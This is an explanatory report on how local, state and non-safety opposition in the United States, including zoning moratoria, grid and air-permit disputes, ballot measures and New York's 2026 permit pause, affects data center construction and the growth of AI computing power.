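# How opposition on non-safety grounds slows AI development

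## What AI companies need and who can withhold it

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies need land, electricity, data and consent to build and sell advanced AI systems. Other people can withhold these, so opposition can slow AI development even when it has nothing to do with the fear that AI might escape human control. Much of the opposition is of this non-safety kind. Residents object to data centers near their homes, households worry about electricity bills, environmental groups fight the exhaust from gas turbines, authors sue over the copying of their books, and unions bargain to protect jobs.

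Safety advocates are a separate, smaller camp whose main concern is catastrophic harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control. They want more progress in alignment, the unfinished work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that the inner workings of models remain poorly understood, and that tests before release do not reliably predict a model's risks in use. Safety advocates disagree about whether delays won by neighbors and electricity customers help.

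### From land and power to capability

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. To train one, a company starts with a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on an enormous number of adjustable connection strengths. The company feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or other material and adjusts the strengths to reduce the network's errors. Running the trained model for users is called inference. Companies need computing power, or compute, to train, test and run AI models.

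The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists compute as one of three inputs that drive progress, alongside data and better algorithms. More compute lets developers train larger models on more data, which improves performance across many tasks. Extra inference compute, which is used when a model runs, also improves performance because newer "reasoning" systems work through intermediate steps before they answer. Inference compute therefore affects both how well a model performs and how many people it can serve.

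AI companies need land and electricity only because the chips that supply compute need a building and power to run. According to a Stanford course page, total usable compute grows only as fast as the weakest link in this chain. A missing grid connection can hold up equipment worth far more than the connection. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study of data center economics for the Carnegie Endowment, cites an estimate that computing equipment makes up about four-fifths of a data center's upfront cost. A company short of sites can still improve its models, however, because an improved algorithm reaches the same performance with less compute.

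*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that training and inference both run in data centers, so a company that loses a site can often choose which of the two to cut. The size of the site limits that choice. Phillips-Robins and colleagues treat a 100-megawatt site as large but below the scale of frontier training. Losing a one-gigawatt campus, which is ten times that size, affects the next frontier model more directly.

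### Chips, land and buildings

Local opponents have almost no control over chips. A few companies design and manufacture the advanced ones, and national governments decide where those companies may sell them. Chips are much easier to control than algorithms because officials can find them, count them and deny them to a particular buyer. In October 2022, for example, the United States barred companies from selling Chinese organizations the chips most relevant to AI, which restricts both training and inference. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* points out that the factories that supply servers and electrical gear to data centers draw little protest.

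AI companies need land for data centers, which the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (2026) defines as physical facilities that house computer systems for managing and transmitting data. In the United States, a city or county usually decides whether a data center may be built on a given plot, and how much say the public gets depends on the existing rules. In Utah, according to the Utah Legislature's *Overview of state and local approvals in Utah* (2026), a project that already complies with the land-use rules generally goes through an administrative review, for which state law does not usually require a hearing. But a project that needs rezoning requires a decision by the local government, and the planning commission must hold a public hearing first. Campaigners therefore try to change the rules before a developer arrives. The AI Now Institute, a research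 organization critical of the industry, recommends in *Zoning & Land Use* that local governments confine data centers to heavy industrial areas.

A council can also adopt a moratorium, a temporary legal halt on accepting, reviewing or approving certain projects. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) gives the example of Birmingham, Alabama, where the council paused new applications for large data centers for 180 days in March 2026 to work out conditions with public input. Two projects already in permitting could proceed under the old rules. A state legislature can take such powers away from councils, which is called preemption. Building and fire officials hold a narrower veto. They inspect backup generators, fuel storage and batteries, and a building cannot open without their approval. In Utah the public has no formal comment period at that stage.

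### Power and cooling

A country can have plenty of electricity and still be unable to supply a particular data center, because the grid must have capacity where and when the data center needs it. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) gives the example of West London, where data centers along the M4 motorway took up so much of the local grid's capacity that housing projects had to wait. Interconnection, the process by which a large power user gets permission and equipment to connect to the grid, can take years. Shortages of transformers and transmission lines cause some of that wait, even when nobody opposes the project.

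In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees interstate power markets, while states regulate generation, local lines and the base rates that customers pay, according to E&E News' *‘The absolute edge of precedent’*. This division causes disputes. Howland (2026) reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* that FERC had turned down most of a proposal by PJM, a regional grid operator, for curtailing large users that lacked matching new generation. FERC said that the plan intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory. State utility commissions have the power that matters most to households, because they help decide who pays for new lines and power plants. Public access to those decisions varies. Utah's law on very large power users, for example, does not require a notice or comment period for each contract.

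Some companies avoid the wait by generating electricity on site, usually with gas turbines, but they then need air permits. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)'s *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers* states that state and local air agencies issue most air permits for data centers. In Utah, a draft permit gets at least 30 days of public comment, some projects must monitor the air for about a year before construction, and a final decision can be challenged in court. Projects with lower emissions can seek a "minor source" permit, which is faster to get. In August 2026, S&P Global reported that the EPA was finalizing a rule to drop the federal requirement for public notice and hearings on these permits.

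Opponents of a power supply can have influence even when they can't get it refused. In a financial model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, one year of delay costs a hypothetical 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life, which is more than it would lose if electricity prices doubled. The three researchers say this figure depends on contestable assumptions about revenue, but it helps explain why a developer might pay for concessions to avoid a long hearing.

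Chips turn electricity into heat, and many cooling systems use water to remove it. In Utah, a project that buys water from an existing supplier often needs no separate state approval, but one that develops its own water rights must give public notice and allow 20 days for protests. People often complain about water use at local hearings, although data centers use little water compared with farms or factories, according to Understanding AI. A site that is refused an air permit, a water right or a grid connection can do less of whatever it was planned for, whether training or inference.

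### Data, workers and customers

Pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, needs vast amounts of text and images, so rules on access to data affect it strongly. Copyright owners can sue over the use of their work, and a court can award damages or restrict what a company may copy. Such a ruling affects the training of future models, but the company keeps its chips and can continue to run its existing models unless the court orders otherwise.

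AI companies need people to label data and rate answers during training, so labor costs and employment rules affect that stage. Unions have so far had more effect on how AI is used than on how it is trained. They can bargain for limits on what an employer does with AI, as Hollywood's writers and actors did in 2023, and they can press cities to restrict driverless cars. Developers can keep training their models under such limits.

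Losing customers can still reduce a company's compute later. Companies build data centers because they expect revenue, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that they may sharply cut investment if that revenue does not come. A boycott or a restrictive contract would have to be large to have that effect.

### The coalitions and their levers

The groups that use these levers want different things. The last column of the table is the most useful for judging how long each group's opposition is likely to last.

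| Coalition | Main aim | Legal levers | What would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbors | Keep out noise, heavy water use and industrial building | Zoning hearings, moratoria, local ballots, lawsuits | Withdrawal of the project; for some, better terms |
| Electricity customers | Avoid paying for data centers' grid costs | Utility commission cases, comments to FERC, elections | Rates that make large users pay their own costs |
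| Environmental and health groups | Cut pollution from turbines and generators | Air permit comments, appeals, lawsuits | Pollution controls or cleaner power |
| Copyright owners | Control or payment for their work | Copyright lawsuits | Licenses, compensation or limits on copying |
| Unions | Protect jobs, pay and working conditions | Collective bargaining, strikes, city and state rules | Contract terms on consent, pay and replacement |
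| Child-safety groups | Protect minors from harmful chatbots | State and federal legislation, lawsuits | Safeguards in products that minors use |
| Safety advocates | Prevent catastrophe and loss of control | Legislation on frontier models | Binding safety rules or a joint pause by leading companies |

Members of each group in the table disagree on some things. Some residents want a data center gone, while others want time to study it or a better deal. Consumer groups have a fairly precise request, that households not bear the cost of connecting large users. JD Supra's *Federal–State Jurisdictional Issues Raised by Data Centers and Large Load Interconnections* records this request in its account of comments to FERC. Labor's demands are far less clear. The journalist Brian Merchant told Understanding AI that even the head of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, would probably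 have no clear answer about the AI policy it wants.

### Stopped, delayed, approved on conditions or built elsewhere

News reports often describe a data center as "blocked" after any successful protest, but the word can cover four outcomes. A project is stopped when the developer abandons it and nobody builds a substitute. It is delayed when it opens at the same site but later than planned. It is approved with conditions when the authorities allow it under changed terms. The AI Now Institute's *Establish Conditional Use Permitting for Data Centers* recommends permits of this kind, which officials can revoke if the operator breaks the terms. The fourth outcome is displacement, in which the blocked capacity is built at another site.

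A vote for a restriction does not show what happened afterward. Miklian distinguishes adopting a rule from applying it to a particular project, and looks for extended follow-up before classifying a project as permanently prevented. Even then, the developer may have replaced the abandoned site with another. After a developer withdrew a plan in Matthews, North Carolina, it proposed a similar one in Stokes County, about a hundred miles away. A developer's threat to leave puts pressure on officials who want the investment, but residents who oppose the project want the developer to leave.

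Suppose a company plans to open a 500-megawatt campus in January 2029. The town demands quieter fans and a payment toward a new substation, the company agrees, and the campus opens on time. These conditions benefit residents but do not change total compute. They would change it only if they limited the computing itself, for instance by capping the power the campus may draw.

If a lawsuit delays the opening by a year, the company lacks 500 megawatts throughout 2029 and has all of it from January 2030. If the town instead refuses permission and the company builds the same campus in the next state, opening four months late, the shortfall lasts four months. The shortfall persists only if the company gives up and nothing replaces the campus.

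Even in that last case, the effect on total compute depends on what is scarce. Developers usually install chips near the end of construction, so the chips meant for the lost campus may go to another company with a finished building. If chips were the bottleneck, the company loses compute but the world's total doesn't change. Total compute falls if the bottleneck was buildings with power, because the chips have nowhere to run. *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026) treats computing as something companies can shift toward regions with more power and land. This supports the view that opposition moves computing elsewhere rather than reducing it, though national barriers to data flows and foreign construction limit how far it can move.

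### The central question

People who care about alignment disagree about whether delay is useful when those who cause it have other goals. Some argue that any slowdown gives alignment researchers time, and that a month's delay from a town's zoning vote gives them as much time as a month's delay from a safety law. They add that neighbors and electricity customers can win delays that safety advocates are too few to win alone.

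Others object that this opposition targets whatever is visible and local, so it may block a site for ordinary inference while frontier training continues elsewhere. Because it isn't motivated by safety, it may also end as soon as a developer offers to pay for a substation. Some also worry about international rivalry. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a tighter race with authoritarian states puts democracies under more pressure to cut corners on safety.

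The factual part of this disagreement is about how much computing growth the opposition prevents and what researchers would do with the extra months. People also disagree about whether it is honest and tactically wise for those who fear a loss of human control to support a campaign about water use when they think the water claims are exaggerated.

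## Town and county restrictions on data centers in the United States

Local disputes over data centers usually stem from talks that residents know nothing about. The developer looks for land with access to power, takes out options to buy it and discusses tax breaks and infrastructure with officials, often under nondisclosure agreements. Miklian notes that these early commitments give the developer reasons to defend a site before construction starts. Residents of Waterloo, Iowa, pressed for a pause when they discovered that city officials had offered a developer tax breaks and a site for one dollar. In Hermantown, Minnesota, residents complained that the city had quietly changed its zoning so that a very large data center would count as "light industrial", and that nobody had told them the company was Google. Adhikari's *Real Fears, Travelling Facts* (2026), an analysis of council meetings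 for the data company GatherGov, reports that the nondisclosure agreements came to light only through public-records requests. A representative of the industry's trade association told Heatmap News, a climate and energy news site, that developers have no common standard for dealing openly with communities.

Residents then find out through an announcement, a zoning application or the local press. Miklian searched for news coverage in 191 counties where a first project appeared in the records between January 2025 and August 2026. By the month it appeared, journalists had reported on the project in 60% of the counties with at least three news outlets and in 40% of those with fewer. In 15 counties, the articles gave the date of an upcoming meeting a median of 12 days in advance, and residents took part in 11 of them.

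If the land lacks the right zoning, the developer must ask for a change and the public gets a hearing. Many boards had never considered where a data center belongs. Fortune (2026) reported in January that some were discussing waivers or writing new ordinances, and that some places had no zoning at all. Julie Bolthouse of the Piedmont Environmental Council, a Virginia conservation group, told OPB's *Data centers are expensive, unpopular* (2026) that local governments evaluate a data center the same way they evaluate a Walmart. The hearings can last for hours, and some cities have moved them outdoors to fit everyone. Officials who side with the developer may lose their seats. Voters in Festus, Missouri, removed several council members in April 2026 after they supported a data center, according to an opinion article in the Miami Herald.

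A town or county council can approve a proposed data center, refuse it, or adopt a moratorium while it writes rules. A developer who meets resistance can offer better terms, withdraw, or sue.

### Howell Township and Saline Township

In Howell Township, Michigan, northwest of Detroit, a developer wanted to rezone about 1,000 acres, most of it farmland, for a data center. The township board adopted a six-month moratorium in November 2025, and the developer withdrew its application in December. The moratorium meant a long wait with no assurance about the rules that would follow. But residents had also packed the hearings, so it is unclear how much the moratorium contributed to the withdrawal.

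In Saline Township, near Ann Arbor, the developer Related Digital planned a campus for OpenAI and Oracle. Fortune (2026) put its cost at $16 billion. In September 2025, the township board refused to rezone the land. Related Digital and the landowners then sued, arguing that the township was practicing exclusionary zoning. Michigan law bars a local government from completely shutting out a type of land use for which there is a demonstrated need. The township settled the following month. Under a consent judgment, a settlement that a court enters as its own order, the campus could go ahead with limits on noise and water use and with payments for local fire services and farmland preservation. Fortune reported that construction began weeks after the board's vote.

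Saline Township therefore ended up approving, with conditions, the project it had refused. The refusal had given the developer a final decision to challenge in court, and a small township can't easily afford a long case against a company with billions of dollars at stake. Howell Township's board had only postponed its decision. A pause is probably harder to challenge as exclusionary, because the township can still allow data centers once it has written its rules.

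### How many places have adopted restrictions

Miklian's nationwide study, published in November 2026, combines 2,191 data center projects from four public sources with a separate inventory of local restrictions. Between January 2017 and October 2026, local governments in 445 of the 3,222 American counties and county equivalents adopted 603 restrictions, 534 of them in 2026. Miklian classifies 502 as active and 46 as extended. The inventory lists 234 of the 603 records as needing further checking, so these totals may change.

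Miklian found no data center project on record in 256 of the 445 counties. Officials there acted in advance, sometimes because of a nearby project. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) gives the example of Superior, Wisconsin, which adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed its data center in neighboring Hermantown. Independence County, Arkansas, cited its limited water supply when it adopted a moratorium through 2031, although nobody had proposed a specific project. Such rules may lead developers to look elsewhere, but a count of canceled projects would miss this effect because there was no project to cancel.

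An actual data center project makes a county much more likely to adopt a restriction. About 27% of counties with a recorded project have adopted one, compared with about 10% of the others. Councils also tend to act quickly. Among the counties where Miklian could date both the project's announcement and the first restriction, 33 adopted the restriction in the month of the announcement or the next five months, and only nine did so in the six months after that. In an average month, about one in every thousand counties adopts its first restriction. The monthly rate was 1.76 percentage points higher in the six months after an announcement.

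### Whether early restrictions prevent construction

Miklian examined the 898 data center projects with a known county and announcement month. For 110 of them, the county adopted a restriction within six months of the announcement. Developers had started building 18 of these 110 projects (16%) by October 2026, compared with 370 of the other 788 (47%).

That difference of about 31 points greatly overstates the effect of the restrictions. Developers had announced 86 of the 110 projects in 2026, so they had ten months at most to break ground. When Miklian compared projects announced in the same month and adjusted for their size, the gap shrank to 7.89 points. Its 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, runs from 16.75 points fewer construction starts to 1.99 points more, so the data are consistent with a substantial effect and also with none. The estimate stayed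 negative and the interval included zero in all the other time windows and follow-up periods Miklian tried.

Miklian's abstract and introduction make stronger claims than these estimates support. The introduction presents restrictions from the first six months as the ones most likely to halt construction. The abstract describes a strong spillover, in which one county's restriction encourages its neighbors to follow. For neighboring counties that share an opposition group, Miklian estimates an increase of 5.76 percentage points in the monthly adoption rate. But the interval runs from -1.22 to 12.73, the estimate is based on five adoptions, and Miklian calls the test inconclusive in the body of the study.

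The dates are another reason for doubt. Developers canceled 24 of the 110 projects, but the recorded cancellation came before the restriction in ten cases, in the same month in six and afterward in only eight. Some of those projects may have failed over money or a grid connection, regardless of what the council did. Miklian also matched projects to restrictions by county, although a city's ordinance has no force in the rest of its county. City rules account for 80 of the 175 matches, so some of the 110 projects may never have been subject to the restrictions they were matched with.

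### Prior opposition and exempt projects

Miklian expected early restrictions to work best where residents had organized before the vote, but found that they worked less well there. The table's last column compares each group with the 788 projects that faced no early restriction, adjusted for announcement month and project size.

| Projects | Number | Construction started | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
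| No early restriction | 788 | 370 (47%) | Baseline |
| Early restriction, all | 110 | 18 (16%) | -7.89 points |
| Early restriction after recorded opposition | 71 | 17 (24%) | -1.35 points |
| Early restriction, no recorded opposition | 39 | 1 (3%) | -20.16 points |

The 18.81-point difference between the two smaller groups has an interval of 6.67 to 31.12, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but it does not establish that protest backfires. Miklian suggests that a permit application gives residents something concrete to organize against and also puts the project beyond the reach of a moratorium that covers only new applications. Residents may also mobilize most against projects that already have land, power and money, and are therefore most likely to go ahead anyway. "No recorded opposition" means only that four databases contained none. Those databases cover the country unevenly,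 and the counties concerned tend to have fewer local news outlets.

Exemptions for projects already under review are common partly because permits give developers rights under the rules in force when officials issue them. A council that changes the rules for a project halfway through approval risks a lawsuit like the one Saline Township faced. Birmingham's pause covers only facilities of 20 megawatts or more whose developers applied after March 3, 2026. Independence, Missouri, paused new applications but exempted a project by the cloud company Nebius. Miklian's 110 projects include this one despite the exemption. Leaving it out widens the adjusted gap only slightly, to 8.76 points, and the interval still includes zero.

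Restrictions approved by voters can also leave existing projects untouched. In April 2026, residents of Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted by about two to one to require a public vote on future projects that seek large local tax breaks. Financial Radars' *Voters Oppose Data Centers in Pioneering Referendum* (2026) notes that the measure did not affect the $15 billion OpenAI and Oracle campus already under development there, though it may deter other developers.

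### Counts of stopped and delayed projects

News reports on the scale of the opposition mostly rely on two trackers. Data Center Watch, a 10a Labs project that sells reports on political risk, counts projects that local opposition has "blocked or delayed". Heatmap Pro, the data service of Heatmap News, counts only projects that developers canceled after local opposition. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) reports a count from a third company, Relae.

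| Tracker | What it counts | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed projects | 48 projects, $156 billion | January–March: 75 projects, $130 billion; April–June: 45 projects, $68 billion |
| Heatmap | Canceled projects | 25 projects, 4.7 gigawatts | January–March: 20 projects; January–September: at least $260 billion |
| Relae | Projects stopped by community opposition | July–September: 7 projects | July–September: 16 projects |

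Data Center Watch's totals for blocked and delayed projects are hard to interpret because *Q1 2026* (2026), the public summary of its first-quarter report, doesn't give a separate figure for blocked projects or a minimum length for a delay. A campus that opens two months late could therefore count as much as one that a developer abandons. Heatmap avoids this problem by counting a postponed project only if the developer gives up.

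Most of the projects on Data Center Watch's list were probably delayed rather than blocked. *The $64 Billion Backlash* (Crosley, 2026) divides the group's first total, $64 billion for May 2024 to March 2025, into $18 billion blocked and $46 billion delayed. The split looks similar for the first quarter of 2026, for which Heatmap counted 20 cancellations, about a quarter of the 75 projects on Data Center Watch's list (Reason, *Expect the Data Center Backlash To Get Worse*, 2026).

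For the first half of 2026, Data Center Watch's broader definition gives a larger dollar figure than Heatmap's narrower one. Data Center Watch's two quarterly figures add up to $198 billion, if no project appears in both. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports a higher total but attributes about $130 billion of it to July through September, which leaves roughly $130 billion for the first half of the year.

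The estimates for the third quarter are harder to reconcile. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports $64 billion in halted investment for those months, about half of Heatmap's figure. Heatmap believes its number is too low, because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. A few very large campuses can also dominate any dollar total. Crosley cites $98 billion for 20 projects in the second quarter of 2025, while TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports $68 billion for 45 projects in the second quarter of 2026.

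Data Center Watch's dollar total fell by almost half in that later quarter, which weakens the claim in its first-quarter summary that the surge was a structural shift and not a cyclical spike. Heatmap's data, however, support the view that opposition kept growing, since the investment canceled from July to September exceeded the total for all of 2025.

Heatmap also found that developers canceled about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026. Miklian's inventory lists a much smaller share as canceled, 95 of 898 projects, but many of the 898 faced no opposition. Neither figure measures how much computing capacity the country lost. Aldrich, a professor, argues in Northeastern University's *Economist Snapshot* that developers who face organized resistance relocate instead of giving up.

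### The ballot measures of November 2026

On November 3, 2026, voters in 39 places decided 42 questions about data centers. By Miklian's count, the restrictive side won all 42, with 60.1% to 88.3% of the vote (median 77.2%). Thirty-two of the questions were binding and ten were advisory. On seven of the advisory questions, a yes vote supported development, and all seven failed. Of the 38 places Miklian could match to 2024 presidential results, 29 had voted Republican.

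*More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) gives a different count from the election reference site Ballotpedia, which found that voters had favored tighter controls in 46 of 47 measures. The counts differ mainly because Ballotpedia included every local vote in 2026 up to November 4, including earlier ones such as Port Washington's. In June, for example, voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centers by 86% to 14%. According to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026), the ban covered at least one project that was almost ready to build.

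Ballotpedia had listed 41 measures for November 3, which leaves six from earlier in the year. If the single exception fell on November 3, 40 of that day's 41 measures went the same way, which contradicts Miklian's finding of no exceptions. If it fell earlier, all 41 did, and the two counts differ by one question. That gap could easily come from how each source groups questions, since Wilmington, Ohio, put four separate rezonings on one ballot.

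Opponents won almost everywhere by any of these counts. But the results come from places where the issue was contentious enough to reach a ballot, so they may overstate hostility elsewhere. Elected officials are also more divided than voters. In October 2026, an 18-month moratorium failed on a 6–6 vote in the Memphis city council, which then passed a 135-day pause 7–5.

### Opponents' reasons

National polls show widespread opposition to local data centers, but the level depends on the question. In March 2026, Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found 71% opposed, including 48% strongly opposed. Only 53% of the same respondents opposed a local nuclear plant. A survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center in February and March found 49% opposed to new data centers. Part of the difference is probably that Annenberg's respondents could say they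 neither supported nor opposed construction, and many did. Gallup also asked specifically about data centers for AI.

Gallup followed up in April by asking people to explain their view in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned the resources that data centers consume, with 18% naming water and 18% naming energy. About a fifth mentioned the local quality of life, a similar share mentioned higher bills or other costs, and 16% mentioned pollution. Most of the remaining concerns were about AI itself. Gallup's summary gives no exact percentage for these, but they clearly came well behind resource use.

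Cost ranks higher in a poll by the consultancy Milltown Partners. According to Fortune (2026), 67% of the 6,872 registered voters surveyed pointed to rising energy bills, and 59% objected that the gains from AI would go mainly to corporations. The second complaint is about who profits from AI, not about losing control of it.

Hearing records show a similar order of concerns. *Local community opposition to data centers is clear and growing* (Rauh, Reece and Simko, 2026) used a language model to classify discussions in 1,707 local government meetings. Land use, infrastructure, electricity, water and other utilities were among the most common topics, each appearing in roughly 25% to 40% of the meetings. Noise and traffic each appeared in about 10% to 15%. Discussion was slightly favorable on balance in meetings where only officials discussed data centers, but overwhelmingly negative in meetings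 dominated by the public. The paper's topic list has no category for AI itself, so the results can't show how often speakers raised it.

In Adhikari's analysis of 3,332 mentions of Google, Amazon and Meta data centers at local meetings, energy and electricity rates also rank first among the negative comments, followed by infrastructure and water. Residents plainly consider water important, whether or not their complaints about it are accurate.

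Opponents online put more emphasis on secrecy. *The Infrastructure Divide* (Koyama, Chen and Saxena, 2026) sorted opponents' arguments on Reddit into categories. Resource use accounted for 42.8% of the arguments and disputed or secretive siting for 34.2%. The other categories concerned politics and corporate accountability, and no category was about the dangers of AI.

AI may still influence people who don't name it as their main reason. In June 2026, the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) asked more than 3,200 adults how much five factors had affected their judgment: local quality of life, local economic effects, the environment, local resources and AI development. Close to 80% of both supporters and opponents had considered all five. But when opponents explained their view in their own words, the words they used most were "water", "resources" and "environment".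 Some may be uneasy about AI but think the local water supply is a stronger argument at a hearing.

Fear of AI doesn't seem to be driving the recent growth in opposition to data centers. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) found that opposition to a local data center had risen from 49% to 61% by June and July. Over the same period, the share of people who expected AI to harm the country barely changed, from 42% to 39%. People who used AI often were more hopeful about its effect on the country, but 60% of them opposed a local data center, close to the 64% of people who never used it.

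Many opponents might accept a data center if they were paid enough. The University of Virginia researchers asked people who did not support a local data center how large a one-time tax rebate would change their minds, and the median answer was $10,000. Paying that to every resident of a median-sized county would cost about $240 million, less than half the cost of a year's delay to a 100-megawatt site in the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues. But answers about hypothetical payments are a weak guide to what people would do, and 22% of the non-supporters said they would need more than $1 million.

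## New York's statewide pause and the 2026 elections

A developer turned away by one county can apply in the next, but a statewide restriction forces it to leave the state or wait. On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed Executive Order 62, which made New York the first American state to pause permits for new hyperscale data centers. The state legislature had passed a bill for a broader pause on June 4, but in early December it had still not sent the bill to Hochul.

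Supporters of the bill raised the same concerns as residents at local hearings. In the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026), Gonzalez, the sponsor, spoke of energy bills, natural resources and pollution, and thanked Food & Water Watch and a coalition of environmental justice groups. The announcement does not mention catastrophic risk from AI.

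### How the order works

Hochul directed the state's Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) to stop processing certain applications to build or expand data centers that use, or could use, 50 megawatts or more. The pause applies to "discretionary" permits, which officials may grant or refuse on their own judgment. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026), these can include permits for wetlands, air emissions, water and stormwater. Local governments can still issue zoning and building permits, so a large data center that needs no discretionary permit from DEC could go ahead. Few are likely to qualify, because their backup generators alone may need an air permit.

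An application can proceed if DEC declared it complete before July 14, meaning DEC had the information it needed to begin a full review. All other applications must wait, including new ones. Kosek and Lee (2026) point out in *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction* that DEC may also require applicants to state in writing whether a project involves a data center, so a developer can't avoid the pause by describing the building vaguely. They interpret the order as not affecting permit renewals for projects under construction, but advise developers to confirm this with DEC.

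The order exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) notes that the exemption covers Empire AI, the state's consortium for academic AI research. New York can therefore keep adding public computing for AI while commercial developers wait for permits.

During the pause, the Department of Public Service, which oversees utilities, must prepare a generic environmental impact statement, which assesses a whole class of projects instead of a single site. The statement must examine energy demand, water, air quality, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities. Hochul also told the department to consider making data centers pay for grid improvements in advance and contribute to an insurance pool. The pool would protect other customers if a utility built equipment for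 a data center that never used it.

The pause ends when the department submits its final statement and findings, though news reports usually describe it as lasting one year. Kosek and Lee, of the law firm Anderson Kill, say the statement is due within 12 months, while the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine says the order sets no deadline. On either reading, the pause could last more or less than a year, depending on when officials finish the review.

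### The legislature's broader bill

Lawmakers introduced the Responsible Data Center Development Act late on a Monday and passed it that Thursday, in the final hours of the session. The vote was 44–16 in the Senate and 102–39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Campaigners had asked for a three-year moratorium. Assembly Speaker Carl Heastie called the one-year version a compromise that combined several bills, according to WAMC's *New York to adopt nation-first moratorium on data centers* (2026).

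| | Executive Order 62 | The legislature's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Size at which the pause applies | 50 megawatts | 20 megawatts |
| End of the pause | When the state submits its final review and findings | One year after the law takes effect |
| Projects that can proceed | Those with applications complete before July 14, 2026 | Those under construction when the law takes effect |
| Electricity and water rates | Officials study how to make data centers pay for grid costs | New rate classes for data centers over 20 megawatts |
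| Payments to host communities | Voluntary guidance for towns that negotiate | Compulsory for data centers over 20 megawatts |
| Construction labor | Suggested terms in the same guidance | Prevailing wages and apprenticeships above 5 megawatts |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Passed but not signed |

The two measures would let different projects through. A developer with a complete application but no construction under way can continue under the order but would have to stop under the bill. A developer that has started building but still needs a new discretionary permit could continue under the bill but has to stop under the order. The bill would also have effects after its pause ended. Burns (2026), in *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation*, reported that large data centers would have to get at least a third of their electricity from renewable sources by 2030,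 and that the bill might affect existing sites with water-intensive cooling.

Hochul's office said the bill was complex and needed more work, according to Kosek and Lee, whereas an order could take effect at once. Acting by order also gave Hochul more control, because state agencies that answer to her now write the review and so determine when the pause ends. The bill would have fixed the length of the pause and imposed duties she had not chosen.

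The election probably mattered too. Bloomberg Government's *New York Lawmakers on Track to Halt Data Center Construction* reported that Democrats had acknowledged they needed to address voters' concerns about data centers before November, when Hochul was seeking another term. The order let her campaign on a pause without accepting the rest of the bill.

Hochul wants to repeal the sales tax exemptions for very large data centers, but only the legislature can do that. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine also sees unsettled legal questions about her order. Developers could argue that a governor has no authority to suspend permit processing, that the order is a new regulation adopted without the required procedure, or that they have a right to continue because of money they have already spent. A later governor could also withdraw the order without the legislative vote needed to repeal a statute.

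### How much computing the pause affects

According to Linklaters (2026), New York's grid operator had nearly 12 gigawatts of data center requests in its queue in May 2026, including more than 8 gigawatts filed in 2025. The Senate's announcement gives a total of about 9.7 gigawatts for 28 large data centers. The larger total may include other kinds of users, since Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026) attributes the 12 gigawatts to large electricity users in general.

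The Senate's figures work out to an average of about 346 megawatts per project, far above the thresholds in both the order and the bill. Lowering the threshold from 50 to 20 megawatts would therefore stop more projects but probably add little to the total capacity on hold. The rule on complete applications is likely to matter more because it can exempt a very large campus. Compute Forecast's *New York Banned Data Centers—Except This Massive Project* reported one such exemption in December.

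The 12 gigawatts greatly overstates how much computing the pause delays. A place in the queue doesn't commit a developer to build, and a project that faces a two-year wait for a grid connection loses no time to a one-year wait for a permit if the two waits run at the same time. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) valued the halted development at $10 billion. That is less than the cost of the single campus in Saline Township, Michigan, so the halted development can be only a small part of the queue.

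State and local pauses also overlap, so adding up the capacity under each can count the same project twice. In East Fishkill, north of New York City, for example, the town board unanimously adopted its own three-year moratorium after a proposal for a one-gigawatt data center. If the state's pause ends in the summer of 2027, the town's will still be in force.

Developers can still look for sites in most of the country. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reported that local bans were holding up 2.3 gigawatts of capacity, compared with 38 gigawatts expected to come online in 2027. New York's pause may have more effect on unannounced projects, because a company choosing among states can't tell what New York's rules will be when the pause ends.

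### What New York has done since July

Hochul gave Empire State Development, the state's economic development agency, 60 days to write guidance for towns that negotiate with developers. The agency released an outline, and the final version was due on September 12, according to Hodgson Russ' *New York State Issues Data Center Community Investment Framework Policy Outline* (2026). Hochul has said that small municipalities, some with only part-time staff, struggle to bargain with large technology companies. The guidance could help them get better terms, but it would also make data centers easier for willing towns to approve.

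*Hochul highlights data center permit pause, plans to protect utility customers* (2026) describes a plan by the Public Service Commission, the state's utility regulator, to make data centers either supply their own energy or pay a premium for power from the grid. As of October, the commission had not set rates or a starting date. Developers who supply their own power may well choose gas turbines, so a rule that protects household bills could add to air pollution.

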